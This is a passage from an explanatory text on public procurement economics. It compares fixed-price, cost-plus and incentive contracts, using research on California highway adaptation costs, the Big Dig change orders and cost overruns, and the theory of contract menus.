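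They suggest that many defence fixed prices rest on the contractor's own cost data, which makes the contracts resemble cost-plus. They acknowledge that this could shrink the effect to nothing but not reverse it. Another possible explanation is that a busy office lacks time both to specify the work and to supervise it. Cost-plus contracts take less drafting but require someone to check the contractor's costs, and official policy prefers a firm fixed price wherever possible. An officer with no time for either job might put a fixed price on a poor specification and deal with the changes later. The defence data do not show whether officers did this.

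The civilian records also allow a rough test of the link that Bajari and colleagues assumed between negotiation and cost-plus. Agencies awarded nearly two in five of their firm-fixed-price contracts without competition, compared with more than half of their other contracts. Negotiation and cost-plus are therefore associated, but loosely, at least under federal rules, so some of the negotiated buildings in the California data may well have had fixed prices.

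Evidence from research contracts suggests that officers' time affects what the buyer gets as well as how it pays. Officers help to draft the requests for proposals and the contract terms, as *Workload and R&D procurement* (2022) explains. A later version, *Bureaucratic Frictions and Innovation Procurement*, again used unexpected retirements, this time at a single federal agency, and found that one additional officer raised the probability that a research contract would produce a patent by 28 percent. Better drafting is one possible reason, though officers with more time might also choose better contractors.

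### Work that nobody can specify and work that a buyer has not specified

If staffing affects contracts for otherwise similar purchases, the type of contract depends on the buyer as well as the work. A buyer may use a loose contract because nobody could describe the work in advance at reasonable cost, as with the repair of the medieval chapel. It may also use one because its staff lacked the time or skill to describe the work, or because a full description would have cost more than it saved.

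Suppose two towns need to repair identical school roofs. In one, the town engineer spends a week measuring the roof, opens it in six places to look for rot, writes a specification and invites fixed-price bids. In the other, the engineer is handling thirty other contracts and hires a roofer by the hour. Someone who saw only the contracts might wrongly conclude that the second roof was harder to describe.

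Other contracts can show whether the buyer lacked the capacity to specify the work or nobody yet knew enough to do so. If another buyer has specified the same kind of work, or the same buyer does so once it has more staff, the obstacle was the buyer's capacity. The answer can also change over time, as it did for the engines. Before the flight tests, nobody knew enough about production costs to set firm targets, and a larger contracting office would not have helped much. After the tests, both sides had the information they needed.

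A fixed price is also imperfect evidence that the buyer has described everything it will need. In Warren and Huff's civilian sample, agencies made substantive changes to 35 percent of the firm-fixed-price contracts after signing, compared with 50 percent of the others. Some of these changes were options already in the contract, but others were change orders or requests for extra work.

This makes it risky to use contract counts to estimate how much work can be specified. Only 15 percent of the civilian contracts lacked a firm fixed price, and the share of work that nobody could specify may be higher or lower than that. Some of those contracts came from overloaded offices and probably covered work that could have been specified. But federal policy pushes officers towards fixed prices, so some of the work that nobody could specify is probably among the other 85 percent.

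## Adaptation costs when a contract must change

A change to a contract has a direct cost, which is the labour, materials and machinery for the extra work, and an adaptation cost, which is whatever the change costs beyond that. Suppose a contractor has agreed to resurface two miles of highway and finds unstable ground underneath. Digging out the weak stretches and filling them with gravel is a direct cost, which the buyer would have paid anyway if the plans had mentioned the unstable ground. Paying for idle crews and lawyers' letters is an adaptation cost, which better plans would have avoided.

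The Bajari–Tadelis model assumes that adaptation costs are higher under fixed-price contracts. The most detailed attempt to measure these costs uses data from highway contracts in California.

### Where adaptation costs come from

A paving job depends on trucks, machines and crews arriving in the right order, and a change can disrupt all of them. In their study of highway paving, Bajari and colleagues say that a change can easily halve the asphalt a contractor lays in a day. If a crew and its machines cost $10,000 a day, a ten-day job done at half speed takes twenty days and costs $100,000 more for the same amount of asphalt.

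One of them had seen this happen while working on a road crew as a student. The crew was laying asphalt over a concrete highway, about 30 years old, with many cracks patched with latex sealer. The hot asphalt heated the sealer, which often burst through the new surface. Labourers had to clean out thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks often waited an hour to unload.

The contractor and the state's engineers then argued about the method. The contractor wanted to use more machines and fewer workers, but the engineers wanted the cracks cleaned by hand because the machines left some sealer behind. The two sides also disagreed strongly about the extra expense and renegotiated it at length. Such disputes are hard to settle because only the contractor knows what the extra work costs it, as with the foundation support in the house extension.

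If the bargaining fails, the dispute may go to arbitration or court. Bajari and colleagues cite estimates that construction change orders are worth $13 billion to $26 billion a year, and that claims and legal disputes could bring the total cost of changes to $50 billion.

Either side may also exploit a change. The contractor may push for the alteration that earns it the most. The buyer may blame the contractor for a delay caused by poor plans and deduct money from the payment. A contractor that expects the plans to fail can prepare for this in its bid.

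### Unbalanced bids

Caltrans, California's transportation department, buys paving through unit-price contracts. Its engineers list the items a job needs and estimate the quantity of each. Contractors bid a unit price for each item, and the lowest total at the estimated quantities wins. Caltrans then pays for the quantities the contractor actually uses, which almost never match the estimates.

In an example from Bajari and colleagues, engineers estimate that a job needs 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. One contractor expects it to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk. The contractor can raise its asphalt price from $25.00 to $26.60 a ton and cut its sidewalk price from $9 to $5 a square yard without changing its total bid.

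| | Asphalt | Sidewalk | Rumble strips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced bid, estimated quantities | $625,000 | $90,000 | $250 | $715,250 |
| Unbalanced bid, estimated quantities | $665,000 | $50,000 | $250 | $715,250 |
| Balanced bid, actual quantities | $750,000 | $63,000 | $250 | $813,250 |
| Unbalanced bid, actual quantities | $798,000 | $35,000 | $250 | $833,250 |

The contractor has the same chance of winning and collects $20,000 more for the same road. (Both final totals in the study's draft are $500 too high.) The extra money is a transfer from the state to the contractor, but unbalanced bids can also make the state choose the wrong firm. A rival that bid $25.20 for asphalt and $9 for sidewalk would lose with a total of $720,250, though its final bill would be $819,250, $14,000 less than the winner's.

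In principle a contractor could go much further. *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions*, a master's thesis by Collin that reworks the data from the published highway study, takes a real Caltrans bid and moves the whole sum onto the one item that overran, leaving every other item priced at zero. The contractor would have received about 56 percent more for the listed items. Contractors rarely try this, because Caltrans can reject a bid with odd prices and can reopen the price of any item whose quantity differs from the estimate by 25 percent or more.

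Bajari and colleagues found only slight skewing in California. If an item's quantity ran 10 percent over the estimate, its unit price was about a quarter of one percent higher. *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* (Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2016) found more skewing on Vermont road projects, where the quantities of some items, such as concrete, often changed and others never did. Contractors earned profit margins 7 to 9 percent higher on items whose quantities the state later increased, and lowered their prices on the rest to stay competitive. Their margin on a whole project rose by 3 to 4 percent.

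### Estimating adaptation costs from bids

Competition should make contractors adjust their bids for the profit or loss they expect from contract changes, as in the Bajari–Tadelis model. A contractor that expects an extra dollar of profit from a change should bid a dollar less, and one that expects to lose a dollar should bid a dollar more. If bids don't move this way, the change must be costing the contractor something that doesn't appear in the payment records.

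Bajari and colleagues tested this in a 2007 draft using 1,938 bids on 414 paving contracts from 1999 and 2000. They looked at three kinds of change:

- Adjustments are renegotiated payments for listed items, usually because the quantity was far from the estimate.
- Extra work is work that the original contract did not describe.
- Deductions are sums that Caltrans holds back for late or faulty work.

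For each bid, they multiplied the contractor's unit prices by the actual quantities and divided the total by the engineers' estimated cost for the same quantities. They checked whether this ratio was higher on jobs with more changes, controlling for factors such as the firm's size and its distance from the site. The engineers' estimates are a good guide to cost, and alone explain almost 99 percent of the variation in the original bids.

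| Change worth $1 | Effect on bid if changes cost nothing extra | Effect found | Implied adaptation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustment | −$1.00 | +$1.57 | $2.57 |
| Extra work | −$1.00 | +$0.96 | $1.96 |
| Downward adjustment | +$1.00 | +$3.71 | $2.71 |
| Deduction | +$1.00 | +$7.36 | $6.36 |

Contractors bid more on jobs that later brought them extra payments. The adaptation cost estimated for extra work is an upper limit because the payment also has to cover labour and materials. If it covers them exactly, it should not affect the bid apart from adaptation costs, which would then be $0.96 per dollar of extra work. Deductions are apparently expensive even though they are small. The median was $6,118, which at $6.36 per dollar would add nearly $40,000 to what the state pays.

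Difficult jobs cost more to build and also need more changes, so contractors might be bidding high because of the difficulty rather than the changes. To separate the two, Bajari and colleagues used the identity of the Caltrans engineer who supervised each job. Some engineers readily agree to changes and others resist them, and the engineer's identity explained 30 to 40 percent of the variation in changes. If Caltrans assigns engineers without regard to difficulty, differences between engineers isolate the effect of changes. The estimates stayed large with this method, and most grew. The method would still mislead if engineers who impose many deductions also demand better workmanship, since that would raise the direct cost of the job too.

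They also estimated a structural model, which assumes that each contractor chooses its most profitable bid. From all the bids, they estimated how quickly a contractor's chance of winning falls as it raises its price, and used that to infer how much profit it would aim for. The rest of the bid must cover its costs, including the cost of adapting to changes. The estimated adaptation costs per dollar of change were $2.66 for upward adjustments, $1.52 to $2.52 for extra work, $8.71 for deductions and $12.07 for downward adjustments.

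The last two figures probably reflect delays and rework on jobs where the two sides have fallen out, which cost far more than the deduction or downward adjustment in dispute. They cannot be the cost of arguing over a dollar, because no sensible contractor would spend $12 to avoid losing $1. Waiving a $1,000 deduction would therefore not save the state $8,710. Both estimates are also imprecise, and the one for deductions could be anywhere from about $1.50 to $16.

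### How large the total is

In the 2007 draft, adaptation costs average about 10.5 percent of the winning bid. The 2014 article gives a range of 7.5 to 14 percent, which is more reliable because the draft's totals are inconsistent. The draft's cautious estimate for all 414 contracts is $189 million, or about $457,000 per contract. But multiplying its estimated cost per dollar of changes by the average dollar value of changes gives about $806,000 per contract, a quarter of the average winning bid.

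Economists who study auctions have mostly worried about another cost to the buyer, the markup a contractor can charge because its rivals are few, far away or unsure of its costs. Bajari and colleagues report in the 2014 article that these markups are much smaller than adaptation costs. In the draft, the comparison depends on which bids are counted. The median profit was 3.6 percent of the engineers' estimate across all bids but 11.9 percent across winning bids, because a firm with unusually low costs can undercut its rivals and still make a large profit. The state pays only the winners, so on the draft's figures the two costs are about equal. The true markup may be lower. Granite Construction, the largest bidder, reported a net profit margin of 2.9 percent, although company accounts measure profit differently.

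Jung and colleagues found that contractors' costs did not rise disproportionately on Vermont projects with renegotiated quantities. Any adaptation costs were too small to detect within a project's total cost. But increasing the quantity of a listed item is a mild change, and the result may not hold when engineers have to redesign the road.

An and Tang (2015), in *Identification and Estimation of Auctions with Incomplete Contracts*, also studied Caltrans contracts, but modeled each change as a bargain in which the state and the contractor divide the gain from a better design. They estimated that winning contractors have significantly more bargaining power than the state, and that markups average about 9 percent. They assume that bargaining wastes nothing, so their model cannot measure what the two sides lose by haggling. Their results do suggest that a contractor may profit from a change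 that Bajari and colleagues would count mostly as a burden.

On balance, the evidence suggests that adaptation costs on California paving jobs were sizeable, but estimates of their size depend heavily on the model. The evidence does not show whether the state should spend more on design, because the records do not include what better plans would have cost. Because all the contracts used unit prices, the study also cannot show how much lower adaptation costs would have been under cost-plus.

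### A theory in which rigid prices prevent trouble

Bajari and Tadelis blame fixed prices for much of the trouble over contract changes. In a 2008 article, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore instead traced trouble to prices that the contract leaves open. They argued that people judge what they get against the best outcome the contract allowed. Someone who gets less feels cheated and retaliates by doing a worse job in ways that no court could punish. For example, a builder might leave rough edges, or an owner might be slow to answer questions.

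Suppose an owner and a builder agree that an extension will cost between $90,000 and $130,000 and leave the exact price until later. The builder feels entitled to $130,000, and the owner feels entitled to pay only $90,000. If they settle on $110,000, each feels $20,000 short, and any other price in the range leaves the same combined shortfall of $40,000. If each retaliates by imposing a loss on the other equal to a quarter of its own shortfall, they lose $10,000 in total. Had they fixed the price at $110,000 when they signed, neither would have felt entitled to a different price. According to Hart and Moore, people accept such a price as fair because they agreed to it while they could still deal with someone else.

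The fixed price can prevent worthwhile work when costs rise. Suppose the extension is worth $150,000 to the owner and normally costs $90,000 to build, but sometimes costs $125,000. In the expensive case, a builder with a fixed price of $110,000 walks away, and the two sides miss out on a $25,000 gain. With the open price, the builder goes ahead for something between $125,000 and $130,000. That leaves only $5,000 to argue about, so the loss from retaliation is $1,250. In this example, the fixed price is better unless the chance of the expensive case is above about 30 percent.

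Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested the idea in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Each buyer offered either a rigid contract with one price or a flexible contract with a range of prices from which the buyer would choose later. Sellers competed for the contract before anyone knew their costs, which were usually low but sometimes high. When costs were high, only the flexible contract allowed a trade. At the end, the seller chose whether to deliver normal or poor quality, and poor quality saved the seller nothing.

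In the experiment, sellers delivered poor quality much more often under flexible contracts, even though buyers paid more on average under them. On ordinary economic assumptions the flexible contract should have been better, because a seller interested only in money would never choose poor quality. Many sellers apparently resented a buyer who could have paid more and chose not to.

The experiment shows that an open price can cause resentment, but its flexible contract was not cost-plus, because the buyer could choose the price at will. A builder who gets back what it spent has less reason to feel cheated, unless the two sides disagree about which costs count. The experiment also did not test discoveries that change the work, such as the cistern under the foundation, because only the seller's costs could change.

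The highway results fit either account. A contractor facing a large deduction may slow down because its managers are busy arguing, or because its crew no longer cares how the road turns out.

Jobs that go exactly to plan would help separate the two theories. If nothing changes, the Bajari–Tadelis model predicts no extra friction under a fixed price. Hart and Moore predict poorer work wherever the parties still had to settle the price, even if the plans were perfect. Payment records are not enough to test this, because they do not show shortfalls in quality that the specification didn't cover. A field test would need independent inspections of comparable jobs, some with the price fixed at signing and others with it left open. To test cost-plus, the comparison would also have to include jobs that reimburse costs under a formula and jobs whose plans failed during the work.

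## Change orders and overruns in fixed-price construction

Owners often choose a fixed price because they want to know what a building will cost. But under the usual American contract forms, the price covers only the work in the drawings and specifications, and the owner pays extra if that work grows. On a large project with poor drawings, the added cost can run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

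### How a change order works

The American Institute of Architects (2017) sets out the procedure in its general conditions, which accompany its fixed-price agreement. Hanahan (2026), in *AIA 2017 A201 General Conditions for Construction*, was still teaching the 2017 edition this April. The general conditions define the contract sum as the amount in the agreement "including authorized adjustments", so the total can rise without either side breaking the contract. The work can change in three ways:

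- A change order needs the signatures of the owner, the contractor and the architect. It records what they have agreed about the work, the price and the deadline.
- A construction change directive needs only the owner's and the architect's signatures. They use it when there is no agreement yet on price or time, and the contractor must start on the change promptly.
- The architect alone can order a minor change that affects neither price nor deadline. A contractor that carries one out without first objecting gives up any claim to extra payment.

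A construction change directive can propose a lump sum, unit prices or cost plus a fee. If the contractor rejects the proposed method, payment defaults to actual cost, according to AIA Contract Documents' *Instructions* for the form. The architect then works out the reasonable cost of labour, materials, rented machinery, permits and supervision from the contractor's itemised accounts, and adds an amount for overhead and profit.

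Suppose the owner of the house extension has signed for $110,000 when the digger hits the old brick cistern. She and the contractor cannot agree on a price, so she and the architect sign a directive. The contractor spends $12,000 removing the cistern and deepening the foundation. The agreement allows 15 percent for overhead and profit, so the architect adds $13,800 to the contract sum, bringing it to $123,800. If the owner then drops a bay window that the contractor had priced at $9,000 but could have built for $7,500, she is credited only $7,500, because the credit for deleted work is its net cost.

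The contractor still bears any overrun on the work in the original drawings. For the cistern, though, the owner has in effect signed a cost-plus contract on terms generous to the contractor, who earns a percentage fee of the kind that federal law forbids on federal cost-plus work. Her main protection is the architect's judgment of which costs were reasonable.

The directive does remove one problem in the Bajari–Tadelis model, where an owner who offers too little for a change doesn't get it. Under the directive, the contractor must do the work and show its accounts. But the two sides can still disagree over whether the work is a change. If a duct needs an extra bend to clear a beam, the contractor may want to bill for it, while the owner may think any competent builder would have allowed for it. The Transportation Research Board (2014), an American research body, considers the changes clause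 probably the most litigated provision in construction contracts.

### Boston's Big Dig

The Central Artery/Tunnel project, known as the Big Dig, replaced an elevated highway through central Boston with a tunnel and added another tunnel under the harbour. The engineering firms Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff managed it for the state as a joint venture. According to Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff's *The Boston Globe's Big Dig* (2003), Massachusetts awarded all the construction contracts at fixed prices after competitive bidding, with unit prices for some items of uncertain quantity.

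In *Artery errors cost more than $1b*, Lewis and Murphy (2003) reported on a year-long Boston Globe investigation of 12,000 changes to more than 150 construction and design contracts. Construction had cost $1.6 billion more than the contracts provided for. The Globe traced $737 million of this to incomplete designs and $357 million to site conditions that differed from the drawings. One design specified 12 inches of gravel under a road that turned out to need 15 feet, which added about $560,000. Another required the contractor to connect an electrical line to a manhole that did not exist.

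The largest example in the article is a contract for tunnels near North Station. The managers estimated the job at about $260 million, and the contractor Jay M. Cashman won it in July 1997 with a bid of $218 million. Engineers redrew the plans nine times in the eight weeks before the bids, and Cashman's project director later estimated that they were at most 65 percent complete. Once work began, Cashman found a nine-foot-wide sewer main missing from the drawings and bedrock about five feet higher than they showed. It sent 1,800 written requests for clarification. By February 2003, the price had grown by $128 million and the job had run 22 months late.

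The joint venture denied that its mistakes had caused the overruns. It blamed site conditions for the growth of the Cashman contract and suggested that Cashman was building a case for a claim. It also divided the $1.6 billion differently:

| Joint venture's category | $ million |
|---|---|
| Changes in project scope | 321 |
| Design development | 263 |
| Site conditions | 357 |
| Schedule adjustments | 152 |
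| Utilities, neighbours and other third parties | 85 |
| Unclassified | 460 |
| Total | 1,638 |

Scope changes, design development and schedule adjustments add up to $736 million, almost exactly what the Globe attributed to incomplete designs, so the two sides were probably describing the same payments. The joint venture regarded much of this as improvements the state had ordered, while the Globe regarded it as work that should have been in the plans from the start.

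The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General sided with the Globe in its *Analysis of Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff's Reply to The Boston Globe's Investigative News Series* (2003). The report counts more than $730 million in changes on contracts that began before the final design was approved, and more than $340 million in changes from site conditions. It accuses the managers of often blaming "site conditions" to hide their failure to investigate the ground. But some changes on the contracts that began early must have had other causes, so the $730 million probably overstates the effect of unfinished designs on those contracts.

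Better drawings would not have saved the whole sum either, since the state would have paid for 15 feet of gravel in any case. The avoidable part is mostly the cost of adapting, such as redesign, overtime and delay. On the Cashman job, the Globe put the cost of failing to survey the old highway at $16 million or more, plus about $10 million in overtime and extra shifts. The joint venture said the missing survey accounted for only $2 million to $5 million of the $16 million.

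The joint venture also defended starting construction before all the designs were ready, arguing that this "fast track" approach increased the cost of changes but saved more than two years and about $1 billion overall. The Inspector General's staff had reviewed hundreds of thousands of project documents and knew of nothing confirming that such a system had replaced the joint venture's ordinary design duties.

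The managers had little financial reason to prevent changes. Lewis and Murphy report that the joint venture had received more than $264 million beyond its original contracts, partly for fixing its own errors. The state rarely tried to recover money. According to the Inspector General, by late 2001 it had recovered $30,000 in six years from about $83.5 million of change orders under review for recovery.

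### Overruns and their baselines

The size of an overrun depends on which earlier figure the final cost is compared with. The Cashman contract overran by 59 percent measured from the winning bid, but by 33 percent measured from the managers' estimate. For the whole Big Dig, a National Academies review gives an original estimate of $2.6 billion in 1982 dollars and a later one of $14.6 billion. In 1982 dollars the later estimate was $8.0 billion, which is 3.1 times the original, compared with 5.6 times if inflation is ignored.

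The $1.6 billion in changes to signed contracts is about an eighth of the $12 billion difference between the two headline figures. Inflation accounts for more than half of that difference, and the joint venture attributed much of the remaining growth to a larger project and environmental measures. A fixed price does not limit cost increases that occur before the contract is signed.

Herweg and Schwarz (2017), in *Optimal Cost Overruns*, collected other well-known cases, whose baselines also differ:

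| Project | Baseline | Later cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbphilharmonie concert hall, Hamburg | Accepted offer, 2006: €241 million | At handover, 2016: €789 million | 3.3 |
| North–South metro line, Amsterdam | Budget, 2002: €1.46 billion | By 2009: €3.1 billion | 2.1 |
| Sydney Opera House | Initial price | Final price | 14.6, or 7.5 after inflation |
| Chemikum, a university building in Germany | Planned cost: €140 million | Final cost: €80 million | 0.6 |

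Famous cases are a poor guide to the average overrun because disasters attract the most attention. The most widely cited averages come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects. In 2002, he and two colleagues reported that 258 transport projects had cost an average of 28 percent more, after inflation, than the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Flyvbjerg's 2023 book with Dan Gardner draws on a larger collection of projects and gives averages of 39 percent for rail, 37 percent for tunnels and 16 percent for roads.

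Critics, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui in a 2018 article, object that a project's scope often changes between the decision to build and the contract. Measuring overruns from the contract leaves those changes out and tends to give a smaller figure. Flyvbjerg's averages therefore show how reliable early budgets are, but not how well fixed prices hold after signing.

### Why costs rise

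Economists and planners have offered four main explanations for overruns, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Overrun measured from | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete design | Contract price | Payments for gaps and errors in the drawings |
| Optimism | Early estimate | Officials who believed the low figure, and forecasts that improve with experience |
| Deliberate underestimation | Figure used to win approval | A higher estimate that officials kept to themselves |
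| Simple design first | Contract price | Upgrades that the buyer wanted |

Herweg and Schwarz proposed the last explanation, that an overrun can be a sign of good buying. They assume that contractors' costs differ more on an elaborate design than on a simple one, and that a buyer can't credibly promise never to renegotiate.

Suppose a town needs a bridge, which it values at 130 with two lanes or 160 with three. The contractor Ash could build two lanes for 100 or three for 120, and its rival Birch could build them for 104 or 140. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, a simplification Herweg and Schwarz also use.

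If the town auctions the three-lane bridge, Birch bids 137, less than its cost of 140, because it expects to gain 3 by persuading the town to switch to two lanes, which would be the better design if Birch built the bridge. Ash wins and receives 137. If the town auctions the two-lane bridge, Birch bids 104 and Ash wins at that price. The town and Ash then agree to add the third lane, which is worth 30 and costs Ash 20. They split the gain of 10 equally, so the town pays 25 more, or 129 in total.

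The final price is 24 percent above the contract price, but the town pays 8 less than it would have for a three-lane bridge with no overrun. Starting with the simple design helps because Birch is a much closer competitor on two lanes than on three. Officials who worry about newspaper stories on the overrun might still choose to start with three lanes, even though it costs more. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* notes that overruns are easy to measure and damage reputations, while it is much harder to tell whether a project was expensive.

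This calculation assumes that renegotiation costs nothing. If adding the lane also caused an adaptation cost of 10, about a tenth of the contract price and within the range estimated for California highways, no gain would be left to split and the town would keep its two-lane bridge. Herweg and Schwarz also considered the risk that talks break down, and found that starting with the simple design remains best if that risk is low, but that a high risk tends to favour starting with the elaborate one.

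They cite field and laboratory evidence that contractors bid lower when they expect to gain from later changes, but acknowledge that no direct evidence shows buyers choosing simple designs for this reason. The Sydney Opera House fits their theory in one respect, since the switch from a fairly flat roof to shells raised the cost of the roof by 65 percent.

On the Big Dig, only scope changes and design development could plausibly be upgrades, and they make up 36 percent of the total. The theory cannot explain the missing sewer main, because leaving a sewer off a drawing does not give the buyer a cheaper design to choose. Incomplete design explains the Cashman contract much better than the theory does.

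Herweg and Schmidt (2017), in *Auctions versus Negotiations*, attribute some of that incompleteness to bidders, who may not disclose better designs or flaws in the plans. A contractor that negotiates directly with the buyer gains by disclosing them before signing, so the theory predicts more design improvements after signing on auctioned contracts than on negotiated ones.

Deliberate underestimation is a more plausible explanation for the Big Dig's public budget than for its contracts. In 1994, the joint venture projected a total of around $14 billion, while state officials publicly insisted the project would stay under $8 billion, not counting inflation. Part of the gap came from accounting differences, but the private figure was much closer to the 2003 estimate of $14.6 billion. In *Accounting tricks hid huge Big Dig overruns*, Farragher, Palmer and Dembner (2000) also accused the managers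 of covering up hundreds of millions of dollars in overruns.

Optimism is harder to tell apart from deceit because both produce low estimates. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued in 2002 that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, yet forecasts had not improved in 70 years. But governments are more likely to approve a project when its estimate is too low, just as Cashman won with a bid well below the managers' estimate. Approved projects would therefore overrun on average even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased.

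### What a fixed price limits

A fixed price limits what the buyer pays for the work in the drawings, as long as the contractor can absorb its losses, which have been heavy on some military development contracts. It also lets the buyer refuse optional additions, such as a grander lobby or a third lane. But if a sewer main lies in the path of a tunnel wall, she must pay for the extra work or give up the tunnel.

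Buyers could set a stricter limit on the overruns they cover. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* quotes the Roman engineer Vitruvius, who wanted to revive a Greek rule under which the treasury covered an overrun of up to a quarter of the builder's estimate and the builder paid the rest from its own property. Under that rule, Cashman would have paid about $73 million of its $128 million overrun. A contractor facing such a risk would either not bid or add a large allowance to its bid, which the buyer would pay even if there were no hidden sewers.

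British supporters of fixed prices in the early nineteenth century argued that needing a lump-sum price forces the architect to work out every detail first. Massachusetts law required complete designs before bidding, but Big Dig officials admitted to the Globe that they put three major contracts out to bid with designs "substantially incomplete" because they had to meet federal funding deadlines. The joint venture maintained that later additions completed the drawings before the bids came in. The three contracts grew by more than $250 million.

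## Incentive contracts between the two forms

An incentive contract splits any saving or overrun between the buyer and the contractor by a formula agreed at signing. Economic theory from the 1980s suggests this should be the usual arrangement, and US defence officials rely on it heavily, but nobody has shown convincingly that it saves money.

### The sharing formula

The two sides first agree on a target cost, which should be the most likely cost of the work, and a target profit. They then agree on s, the contractor's share of any difference between the target and the actual cost, and usually on a ceiling, the most the buyer will pay. Below the ceiling,

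**price = actual cost + target profit + s × (target cost − actual cost)**

Suppose the target cost is 100, the target profit is 10, s is 0.4 and the ceiling is 120. If the work costs 110, the price is 110 + 10 − 4 = 116, and the contractor's profit falls from 10 to 6. If the work costs 90, the price is 104 and the profit is 14. The price reaches the ceiling at a cost of about 116.7. Above that, the contractor bears every further unit of cost, and at 130 it loses 10.

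If s is 1, the actual cost cancels out and the price is always 110, as in a fixed-price contract. If s is 0, the price is the actual cost plus 10, as in a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee. The table shows what the buyer pays in each case and under a capped version of cost-plus that builders often use.

| Actual cost | Cost-plus (s = 0) | Cost-plus, capped at 120 | Incentive contract (s = 0.4, ceiling 120) | Fixed price (s = 1) |
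|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 104 | 110 |
| 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 110 | 120 | 120 | 116 | 110 |
| 130 | 140 | 120 | 120 | 110 |

*Free-Riding in Procurement Design* (Barbosa, 2009) describes such contracts more simply, as a fixed sum plus a fraction of the actual cost. The incentive contract above pays 50 plus 60 percent of cost, up to the ceiling. This form shows why contractors care about the target. Raising the target cost from 100 to 110 raises the fixed sum from 50 to 54, so the contractor earns 4 more even if the actual cost does not change.

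Disputes over the target can continue after the work is finished. *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?* (Arnold, McNicol and Fasana, 2009) mentions a contractor that sued the government after the final settlement, arguing that changes outside the original scope had caused its poor cost record, and won.

Incentive contracts suit work that the buyer can describe but cannot price accurately. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives examples of firm-fixed-price and incentive contracts in *Fixed-Price-Incentive Contracts* (2021). The Army bought sensors at a firm fixed price because the contractor's proposals had mostly come within 4 percent of actual cost for five years. The Air Force bought satellite equipment on an incentive contract after learning what the work cost from an earlier cost-reimbursement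 contract.

Sharing can also settle a disagreement about cost. The Army and a helicopter manufacturer were $100 million apart on a firm fixed price for airframes, and they reached a deal after switching to an incentive contract. If a buyer expects a cost of 1,200 and the contractor expects 1,300, a fixed price halfway between their positions leaves each expecting to end up 50 worse off than it thinks fair. With a target cost of 1,250 and equal sharing, each expects to be 25 worse off, because the price will change by half the difference between the actual cost and the target.

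### Why some sharing usually beats none

McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, concluded that when several contractors bid for a government job, the best contract of this linear kind is never cost-plus, may be fixed-price, and is usually an incentive contract. The buyer must weigh the contractor's incentive to limit costs against the benefits of sharing risk and stimulating competition among bidders.

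Suppose a contractor that bears a share s of its costs cuts them by 10s, and wants 5s² in compensation for the effort and 7.5s² for the risk. The compensation for risk rises with the square of the share, as it does in standard models. The buyer pays both amounts through the bid, so she gains 10s − 12.5s² compared with cost-plus. Considering only incentives and risk, she does best with a share of 0.4, which leaves her 2 better off, while a fixed price leaves her 2.5 worse off.

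Cost-plus is never the best contract in this calculation, because raising the contractor's share from zero to 1 percent saves 0.1 in costs, while the extra effort and risk together cost only about 0.001.

Sharing costs also makes bidding more competitive. Suppose one contractor expects the job to cost 100 and its only rival expects 110. In a fixed-price auction, the cheaper contractor can bid just under 110 and make a profit of nearly 10. If the buyer pays 60 percent of the costs, the rival's disadvantage shrinks from 10 to 4, and the winner's profit falls to just under 4. If the buyer pays all the costs, the disadvantage disappears, but the buyer can no longer tell from the bids which contractor is cheaper. A fixed price is best only if contractors hardly mind risk and the leading bidders have similar costs.

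Bajari and Tadelis reach a different conclusion because in their model the work may change after signing. In McAfee and McMillan's model the job stays the same, so cost-plus has no advantage except insurance, and a contract with a tiny share insures the contractor almost as well. When the work changes, the parties have to revise the target cost. If setting and revising it costs 3 on average however small the share, cost-plus beats the best incentive contract above, which gains only 2.

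The disagreement therefore depends on whether that trouble shrinks with the contractor's share. A contractor that bears 1 percent of the cost has little reason to fight over the target, since raising it by 10 earns the contractor only 0.1. But the buyer still needs someone to estimate the cost of each change, and that takes just as much work when the share is small.

Barbosa has another explanation for weak incentives, which does not involve changes. A contractor that finds a better way to repair trains for one city can use it in the next, so the second city benefits from incentives that the first one paid for. Each city ignores the benefit to the other and offers the contractor too small a share. Barbosa concludes that if one contractor serves enough buyers, they would all do better under a rule requiring fixed prices. His evidence that contractors learn this way comes mostly from French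 public transport, and he offers only an illustration for construction.

### Letting the contractor choose

A buyer who does not know how efficient a contractor is can offer it a choice of contracts. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1986 that the best menu contains a range of incentive contracts, each pairing a fixed sum with a different share of the costs. The most efficient contractors choose a fixed price and the least efficient choose cost-plus. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) explains that a fixed price leaves a low-cost company with a profit and a high-cost company with a loss, so only the low-cost company wants it.

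Suppose that without special effort a contractor's costs could be anywhere between 90 and 110, all equally likely. The contractor knows the figure but the buyer does not. Any contractor can cut its costs by 10, but would need to be paid at least 5 to make the effort. For simplicity, the cost-plus fee is zero.

Under cost-plus, no contractor makes the effort to cut costs, and the buyer pays 100 on average. A single fixed price that every contractor would accept has to be 105, because the least efficient one would spend 100 and make an effort worth 5. If the buyer instead offers a choice between a fixed price of 90 and reimbursement, a contractor with a natural cost of 93 takes the fixed price, cuts its costs to 83, and has 2 left after accounting for its effort. A contractor with a natural cost of 100 would lose 5 on the fixed price, so it chooses reimbursement. Contractors with natural costs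 below 95 take the fixed price, those above 95 choose reimbursement, and the buyer pays 99.4 on average.

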